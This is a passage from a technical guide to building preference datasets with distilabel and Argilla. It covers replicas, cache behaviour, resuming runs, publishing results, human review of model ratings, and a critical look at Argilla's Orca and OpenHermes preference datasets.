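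The sequential setting may have a more serious problem: the run could hang when the loader has several batches. In the source code, the main process requests more rows from the loader when a later step returns a batch or has too few rows waiting. With the loader alone in its stage, no later step is running, so if the first batch already contains enough rows for the next steps, nothing in the code appears to request the second. A loader batch size of 100 would avoid this in the running example. The two groups above avoid it by keeping `answer_a` in the same stage as the loader.

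### More copies and more machines

With more GPUs, a developer can run several copies of a slow step, which distilabel calls replicas:

```python
from distilabel.steps import StepResources

answer_a = TextGeneration(
    name="answer_a",
    llm=vLLM(model="model-a"),
    resources=StepResources(replicas=2, gpus=1),
)
```

The two replicas take batches from the same queue, so each handles about 10 of the 20 batches if they're equally fast. Each replica loads its own copy of the model. The resources in Argilla's *StepResources* apply to each replica, so this task needs two GPUs. Argilla's *Assigning resources to a Step* shows that the user can also set these numbers when the run starts. Generator and global steps always have one replica, and distilabel logs a warning if the user requests more.

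Replicas are less useful for a remote model. With batches of 5, adding a second replica raises the number of simultaneous requests from 5 to 10, but so does increasing the batch size to 10. With the second replica, though, a slow reply delays 5 rows instead of 10.

Distilabel added replicas in version 1.3.0. Ecosyste.ms lists a fix in 1.5.3 for pipelines that got stuck when a step had several replicas, so version 1.5.3 or later is a better choice for pipelines that use them.

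A local pipeline runs on one computer. Distilabel's `RayPipeline` runs on several, using Ray, an open-source system for distributing Python programs across a cluster. Argilla's *Scaling and distributing a pipeline with Ray* describes the local version as sufficient for most preference datasets, especially when an external service runs the models.

If a script runs inside a Ray cluster, an ordinary `Pipeline` switches to `RayPipeline` automatically. The switch does not pass on `load_groups`, although Argilla promises that users don't have to change any code. A pipeline that needed separate stages to fit its models in memory might then try to load all the models at once.

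Large batches can also slow down the queues. With `use_fs_to_pass_data=True`, the main process writes each batch to storage and sends the step its location. Distilabel always does this for global steps, because their single batch can be very large. The default location is a local cache folder, but the user can choose cloud storage:

```python
distiset = pipeline.run(
    use_fs_to_pass_data=True,
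    storage_parameters={"path": "s3://my-bucket/batches"},
)
```

On a cluster, every machine that handles a batch must be able to reach this location. Scripts that call `run` repeatedly should create a new `storage_parameters` dictionary each time. Distilabel removes `path` from the dictionary during the first run, so if `path` was the only entry, the second run reverts to the local folder without warning.

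### When distilabel reuses outputs

The 300 model calls are usually the expensive part of the example, so distilabel saves the output of every step. Argilla's *Pipeline cache* describes three checks that decide whether a new run matches an old one:

1. The pipeline has the same name.
2. It has the same signature. This is a SHA-1 hash, a short code that distilabel computes from the step names, their connections and any routing functions.
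3. It has the same aggregated signature, which is a hash of the signatures of all the individual steps. These depend on settings such as the model and temperature.

The folders in the cache follow the same order:

```
compare-two-models/
├── steps_data/
└── PIPELINE_SIGNATURE/
    └── executions/
        └── AGGREGATED_SIGNATURE/
            ├── batch_manager.json
            ├── stages.json
            ├── pipeline.yaml
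            ├── pipeline.log
            └── data/
```

If all three match and the old run finished, distilabel returns the old dataset. If only the name matches, it can still reuse individual steps from `steps_data`, which all pipelines with that name share. A user can therefore add a step at the end of a finished pipeline without rerunning the earlier ones. Before version 1.4.0, distilabel could resume or reload an unchanged pipeline but could not reuse steps from a changed one.

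For the running example, the intended results are:

| Change since the last run | Repeated calls | Reused calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 300 |
| A different model C | 100 | 200 |
| A different model A | 200 | 100 |

An identical rerun doesn't execute any steps, including `to_argilla`, so if someone has deleted the records in Argilla, running the same script again will not upload them.

If model C is replaced, distilabel keeps both sets of answers and repeats the ratings. The formatter and the Argilla step also run again because their input has changed.

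Changing model A also affects the steps after it. B's answers are still valid, but `group` has to build new pairs and C has to rate them, which adds 100 rating calls to A's 100. According to a comment in the source code, distilabel restarts changed steps "as well as their successors". Argilla's cache guide is less clear, because it mentions rerunning only the changed steps when a parameter changes. If that were literally true, the dataset would combine A's new answers with ratings of its old ones.

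Before the run starts, distilabel logs every step by stage and marks those with reusable results as "results cached, won't be loaded and executed". After a change to model A, `rate` should not have that mark.

### When the cache is misleading

With a temperature above zero, model A can give a different answer each time, but an identical rerun returns the saved answer. A researcher who runs the pipeline three times to see how much the ratings vary will get three identical datasets, so the variation will appear to be zero. A cached result can also be out of date if a provider updates a model without changing its name.

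The simplest solution is `pipeline.run(use_cache=False)`, which repeats all 300 calls but also deletes the saved leaf outputs of a previous run with the same signatures. The researcher should save each dataset elsewhere first or give each run a different pipeline name.

Since version 1.4.0, users can also set `use_cache=False` on a single step. Setting it on `rate` repeats the 100 ratings and the steps after them but keeps the answers. On an identical rerun, the code searches the graph for steps with caching off, but stops after clearing the first one it finds and that step's successors. If both answering tasks have `use_cache=False`, distilabel therefore appears to rerun `answer_a` but keep the old answers from `answer_b`. The search also skips generator steps, so a task that generates instructions without any input would probably return its old ones even with caching off.

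Editing a custom step's code probably doesn't change its signature. The commit list in CodSpeed's *Add cache at `Step` level* includes a signature method for serializable objects (those distilabel can save to a file), and a step's saved form contains its class name and settings but not its code. If a developer changed `AnswerLength` to count words instead of characters, a rerun would probably return the old character counts. Turning off that step's cache during development avoids this.

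A loader that refers to a dataset on the Hugging Face Hub has a similar weakness, because its settings stay the same if someone changes the dataset but keeps its name. Since version 1.4.0, `LoadDataFromHub` has had a `revision` parameter that lets a user name the exact version, and specifying a new revision should count as a change.

### Stopping and resuming

When the user presses Ctrl+C once, distilabel lets the steps finish their current batches, returns waiting batches to the batch manager and saves its state. Running the same script again continues from there, provided the user has left caching on. If 40 instructions had gone through the whole pipeline and no others had started, the second run would make 180 calls instead of 300.

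In the source code, a second press of Ctrl+C only logs a message to press again, and a third is meant to force the exit. According to Argilla's pipeline guide, the second press already forces the pipeline to stop and may lose some outputs. Even the third press may not work, because the code that handles the second returns without releasing a lock that both the forced exit and the normal shutdown need. The program could then freeze until the user ends it through the operating system. Pressing Ctrl+C once and waiting is best, even if a slow model takes a while to finish its batch.

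Distilabel also saves its state as it processes each batch, which limits the damage from a sudden crash. The rows most at risk are those in progress and those in the write buffer, which holds finished leaf rows until distilabel writes them to disk. The buffer's default size is 50, and a forced exit doesn't write its contents to disk. A smaller `dump_batch_size` in the pipeline's definition reduces the possible loss but makes distilabel write more often.

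A developer can also look at the partial results without resuming the run. Argilla's *Caching*, a guide to version 1.1, does this by passing the `data` folder to `create_distiset`:

```python
from distilabel.distiset import create_distiset

partial = create_distiset(data_folder)  # path to the run's data folder
```

This makes no model calls and returns only the rows that had already reached the disk.

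## Publishing the results and reviewing them in Argilla

When a run finishes, distilabel returns a Distiset, a Python dictionary with one subset of data for each leaf step. The running example ends in two leaf steps, so it has two subsets:

```python
distiset["to_dpo"]["train"]      # 100 rows with preference pairs
distiset["to_argilla"]["train"]  # the same 100 rows without the pairs
```

If there is only one subset, distilabel names it "default" instead of naming it after the step. The source code in Argilla's *Distiset* counts only the subsets that contain data. If the Argilla step produced no rows, the other subset would be named "default", and a script that reads `distiset["to_dpo"]` would fail.

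### A finished row

Suppose one of the 100 instructions is the arithmetic question from Argilla's `UltraFeedback` example, and model C gets the ratings the wrong way round. The row in `to_dpo` would look roughly like this:

```python
{
    "instruction": "How much is 2+2?",
    "generations": ["4", "and a car"],
    "model_names": ["model-a", "model-b"],
    "ratings": [1, 5],
    "rationales": ["...", "..."],
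    "model_name": "model-c",
    "distilabel_metadata": {...},
    # The formatter adds the columns below
    "prompt": "How much is 2+2?",
    "prompt_id": "...",
    "chosen": [...],    # the conversation ending in "and a car"
    "chosen_rating": 5,
    "rejected": [...],  # the conversation ending in "4"
    "rejected_rating": 1,
}
```

The formatter can also add `chosen_model` and `rejected_model`. One preference dataset on Hugging Face has all these columns, but everything from `prompt` onwards has the type "null", which means that every value is empty. The answers and ratings are present, so the formatter probably failed on every batch. In Hugging Face's *distilabel-example*, even the `generation` column and the raw model outputs are empty. Because failed rows don't stop a run, people can publish datasets like these without noticing. Counting the empty values first takes a few lines:

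```python
for name, splits in distiset.items():
    data = splits["train"]
    empty = {c: sum(v is None for v in data[c]) for c in data.column_names}
    print(name, len(data), empty)
```

The raw prompts and replies in the `distilabel_metadata` column may contain text that the developer doesn't want to share. A pipeline setting called `enable_metadata`, off by default in Argilla's version 1.1.1, is supposed to control whether the column appears in the dataset. In the current code, however, distilabel looks for the column's name among the names of the splits, such as "train", so it appears to keep the column whatever the setting. The developer can remove it by hand:

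```python
for name in distiset:
    distiset[name] = distiset[name].remove_columns("distilabel_metadata")
```

`distiset.train_test_split()` probably breaks on the result of a run because of the same confusion between a dataset and a set of splits. Calling `train_test_split` on `distiset["to_dpo"]["train"]` avoids the problem.

### Uploading to the Hugging Face Hub

```python
distiset.push_to_hub("my-team/two-models", private=True, include_script=True)
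```

Each subset becomes a separate configuration in one repository, so other users can load `to_dpo` without `to_argilla`. Distilabel can upload several other files with the data:

| File | When distilabel uploads it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset card (`README.md`) | By default | A sample row from each subset, a command for rerunning the pipeline, and citations |
| `pipeline.yaml` | With the card | Steps, connections, settings and prompts |
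| `pipeline.log` | With the card | Messages from the run |
| `artifacts` folder | If a step saved any | Extra files, such as a chart of text lengths |
| Python script | With `include_script=True` | The program that called `push_to_hub` |

Setting `generate_card=False` stops distilabel from uploading `pipeline.yaml` and `pipeline.log` as well as the dataset card. The citations come from the steps' documentation and, according to Argilla's *Using the Distiset dataset object*, let Hugging Face link the dataset to the papers whose methods it uses. The running example has no artifacts, which distilabel introduced in version 1.4.0, according to Ecosyste.ms.

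New repositories are public unless the developer sets `private=True`. This setting has no effect on an existing repository, so uploading private data to a public one would publish it.

Argilla's *Frequent Asked Questions (FAQ)* says that sharing a pipeline does not expose the user's API keys. However, distilabel uploads the script exactly as it is, including any keys written in it. Argilla's export examples pass the API key directly to the step, so anyone who fills in a real key and then shares the script will publish the key. Keeping the key in an environment variable is safer.

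Distilabel chooses which script to upload to the Hub by checking which program is currently running. If one script runs the pipeline and another uploads the result, distilabel uploads the second script. In a Jupyter notebook, it would probably upload Jupyter's launcher file.

### What another person can reproduce

Another person can inspect the pipeline by running Argilla's command `distilabel pipeline info --config`, followed by the web address of `pipeline.yaml`. The command prints the steps, their parameters and their connections. The person can then run the same graph on the instructions in the dataset. Steps that don't call a model should give the same results from the same input, so the formatter should turn the published ratings into the same preference pairs.

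The models' answers will probably differ from the originals, because the temperature is above zero and the provider may have changed or withdrawn a model since the first run. The cache could return the original answers, but it stays on the developer's computer. Anyone checking whether A beats B should therefore generate new answers and compare the overall results, without expecting individual rows to match.

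Using local models removes one source of variation if the developer records the exact version of the weights. Anyone else running the pipeline also needs the same version of distilabel and the source code of any custom steps. In the running example, the `to_argilla` step cannot load without an Argilla address and key, so anyone without a server would have to remove it.

### Saving to disk

`distiset.save_to_disk("two-models")` writes the data, card, pipeline file, log and any artifacts to a folder, and `Distiset.load_from_disk("two-models")` reads them back. Both also work with cloud storage. Unlike `push_to_hub`, `save_to_disk` has separate settings for the card, the pipeline file and the log, and it cannot include the script.

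It is best to use a new folder for each run. If the folder already contains `pipeline.yaml` and `pipeline.log`, distilabel saves the new data but keeps the old versions of these two files. The folder could then contain answers from one model and a pipeline file that lists a different model.

### Sending rows to Argilla

The other leaf step in the running example, `PreferenceToArgilla`, sends the rows to Argilla for people to review. The developer first needs a running Argilla server, which Hugging Face can host. The step reads the server's address and API key from the environment variables `ARGILLA_API_URL` and `ARGILLA_API_KEY`.

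When the step loads, it creates a dataset in Argilla. It then turns each row into a record with three parts:

| Part | In the running example |
|---|---|
| Fields, which the reviewer reads | An identifier, the instruction and the two answers |
| Questions, which the reviewer answers | A rating from 1 to 5 and a written reason for each answer |
| Suggestions, which fill in the form beforehand | Model C's ratings and rationales |

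The identifier is a hash of the instruction, so a reviewer can use it to find other records with the same instruction. Records arrive in Argilla while the pipeline is running, so people can start reviewing before all the answers are finished. For pipelines with a single answer per instruction, `TextGenerationToArgilla` lets reviewers mark only whether the answer is good or bad.

Some details in Argilla's source code can cause trouble:

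- The step skips any suggested rating that is not a whole number stored as a Python integer, and gives no warning. A custom judge that returns `4.0` or `"4"` would produce records without suggested ratings. Argilla's own example has this problem because it passes the ratings as text.
- Only the first answer's rating is compulsory. A reviewer can submit a record without rating the second answer, which leaves nothing to compare.
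- A dry run uploads its row too.
- Running the step again with the same dataset name appears to add new copies of the records.

A developer can avoid the last two problems by leaving `to_argilla` out of the pipeline and uploading the rows after checking them. With `to_dpo` as the only leaf, its subset is called "default":

```python
rows = distiset["default"]["train"].to_list()
upload = PreferenceToArgilla(num_generations=2, dataset_name="two-models-checked")
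upload.load()
next(upload.process(rows))
```

This makes no model calls, so it is also a cheap way to restore records that someone has deleted from Argilla.

### One record through review

In Argilla, the arithmetic question starts in the "Pending" queue. The reviewer sees the answers "4" and "and a car" with the suggested ratings 1 and 5 already filled in. They change the ratings to 5 and 1, correct the rationales if necessary and click "Submit". They could also save the record as a draft or discard it. If model C's ratings had been right, they could have clicked "Submit" without changing them, as Argilla's *Annotate your dataset* explains.

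Suggestions save time, but they may influence the reviewer. Agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes more, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that model C is a good judge. To test the judge, the developer needs ratings from people who haven't seen C's. One way to collect these is to connect a second `PreferenceToArgilla` step directly to `group`, with a different dataset name. The rows have no ratings at that point, so the form starts empty.

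The order of the answers can also affect ratings. The record doesn't show the models' names, but if model A's answer always comes first, any preference for the first answer will favour A. Shuffling each pair before the rating step, and keeping track of the order, would reduce this problem for both model C and the reviewers.

Distilabel's part ends when it uploads the record. The reviewer's correction stays in Argilla, and `to_dpo` still has "and a car" as the chosen answer. Getting the corrected ratings back requires Argilla's own Python client, as in this example adapted from Hugging Face's *Use your annotated dataset*:

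```python
import argilla as rg

client = rg.Argilla(api_url="...", api_key="...")
dataset = client.datasets(name="two-models")

completed = rg.Query(filter=rg.Filter([("status", "==", "completed")]))
reviewed = dataset.records(completed).to_datasets()
reviewed.push_to_hub("my-team/two-models-reviewed")
```

A record is "completed" when it has the required number of submitted responses. It may also have draft or discarded responses, so the developer should keep only the submitted ones. If several people reviewed the record, the developer has to decide how to combine their ratings.

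The exported dataset does not yet contain corrected preference pairs. To create them, the developer can put the human ratings into a `ratings` column and rerun distilabel's formatter, which would then choose "4".

The developer can share the whole review project by calling `dataset.to_hub(...)`. Argilla's *Importing and exporting datasets and records* explains that this exports the form's settings as well as the records, so another team can open the project on its own Argilla server.

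### Letting a model label records in Argilla

`ArgillaLabeller`, which distilabel added in version 1.4.0, takes records already in Argilla. It gives a model the record, a question from the form, and optionally the annotation guidelines and some examples people have already labelled. The task checks that the reply is a valid answer and returns it as a suggestion.

In Argilla's example, the script uses Argilla's client to fetch five completed records as examples and five pending ones for the model to label. After distilabel produces the suggestions, the client attaches them to the records and saves them. A person can then review them as usual. Hugging Face's *How to build a custom text classifier without days of human labeling* uses this approach to label the sentiment of computer-component reviews.

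For the running example, `ArgillaLabeller` would need 200 calls to rate both answers in each record, compared with 100 for `UltraFeedback`, because it answers one question at a time. But it can use the reviewers' own ratings as examples, so a developer could have people rate 20 records and use those ratings to guide it on the other 80.

### The Intel Orca preference pairs

Argilla used an early version of distilabel to clean `orca_dpo_pairs`, a dataset from Intel with 12,859 pairs of answers. The dataset always listed the answer from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 as the better one. Argilla suspected that this was sometimes wrong, so it had GPT-4 Turbo rate both answers in each pair, after shuffling them to reduce the effect of their order on the ratings.

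Distilabel did the rating, and ordinary Python code outside the pipeline did the shuffling and filtering. Argilla's *Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial for Distilabel 0.6.0, gives the code, which uses the old design with a "labeller" and no generator, so it won't run on version 1.0 or later.

GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the original choice in about 7,000 pairs, preferred the other answer in about 2,000 and gave equal ratings in about 4,000. The tutorial's code also counts a pair as a tie if its rating is missing, so some of the ties may be failed ratings. Argilla then kept only the pairs that were not ties, had a preferred answer scoring at least 8, and did not overlap with the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This left 5,922 pairs, a reduction of 54%.

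Argilla used these pairs to train OpenHermes 2.5, a model with about 7 billion parameters, by direct preference optimization (DPO). This method makes a model more likely to produce the chosen answer and less likely to produce the rejected one. Argilla's *distilabeled OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B* compares the result with a model that someone else had trained on the original pairs using the same recipe:

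| Training pairs | Average of four benchmark suites | GSM8K | ARC (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (OpenHermes before DPO) | 52.42 | 26.08 | 64.93 |
| Original | 53.51 | 61.30 | 66.55 |
| Cleaned | 54.04 | 66.34 | 66.04 |

Cleaning the data raised the average by about half a point and the mathematics score by five points, while the ARC score fell slightly. These gains are small and come from single training runs, so chance could explain some of them. There was also no comparison with a simpler cleaning method.

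The tutorial presents the result as a model trained on half the data outperforming one trained on all of it, which may be misleading. Training on the cleaned data ran for 200 steps and used only about 3,200 pairs. If the earlier model was trained for the same number of steps, it also used only part of its dataset. The experiment is better evidence that the quality of the pairs matters than that a model can learn as much from fewer of them.

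Argilla's README credits this dataset to AI feedback and human curation, although the filter behind the benchmark results was automatic. The README also gives a clearer example of what human review can achieve, in which people browsing the original UltraFeedback dataset in Argilla found a bug in the code that had generated it. A judge model that rates one row at a time would probably miss such a bug.

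### OpenHermesPreferences

OpenHermesPreferences is much larger, with about one million preferences, but distilabel did a smaller share of the work. The project started with an existing dataset of instructions and answers called OpenHermes and added two more answers to each instruction. According to Argilla's *Introducing OpenHermesPreferences*, the work was divided as follows:

| Work | Who did it | Tool |
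|---|---|---|
| Answers from Mixtral | Hugging Face's H4 team | llm-swarm |
| Answers from Hermes-2-Yi-34B | Argilla | distilabel |
| Ranking the two new answers and the original | H4 team | PairRM, a model that compares answers |

The dataset is therefore evidence that distilabel could generate answers on a large scale, but not that it could handle AI feedback on that scale. In its announcement, Argilla does not give the distilabel version or any results from models trained on the data. It says that all the scripts are public and shows how to select preferences by their original source, for example to train a model on mathematics.

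### Argilla's maintenance

Argilla's original authors have moved on, as have distilabel's. According to Argilla's README, the project will get bug fixes and patches but no new features, and volunteers are invited to become maintainers. Argilla's latest version on the Python package index is 2.8.0.

This is probably acceptable for a project like the running example, because Argilla already has the rating form, suggestions and export functions that the project needs. A team that needs a new type of question would have to build it or choose another tool.

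The connection between the two projects is a bigger risk, because a change in Argilla's client could break `PreferenceToArgilla` until someone updates distilabel. A team that relies on it should record which versions of the two packages work together and export its reviewed records regularly. If the team later changes review tools, it can remove `to_argilla` without affecting the steps that generate and rate the answers.
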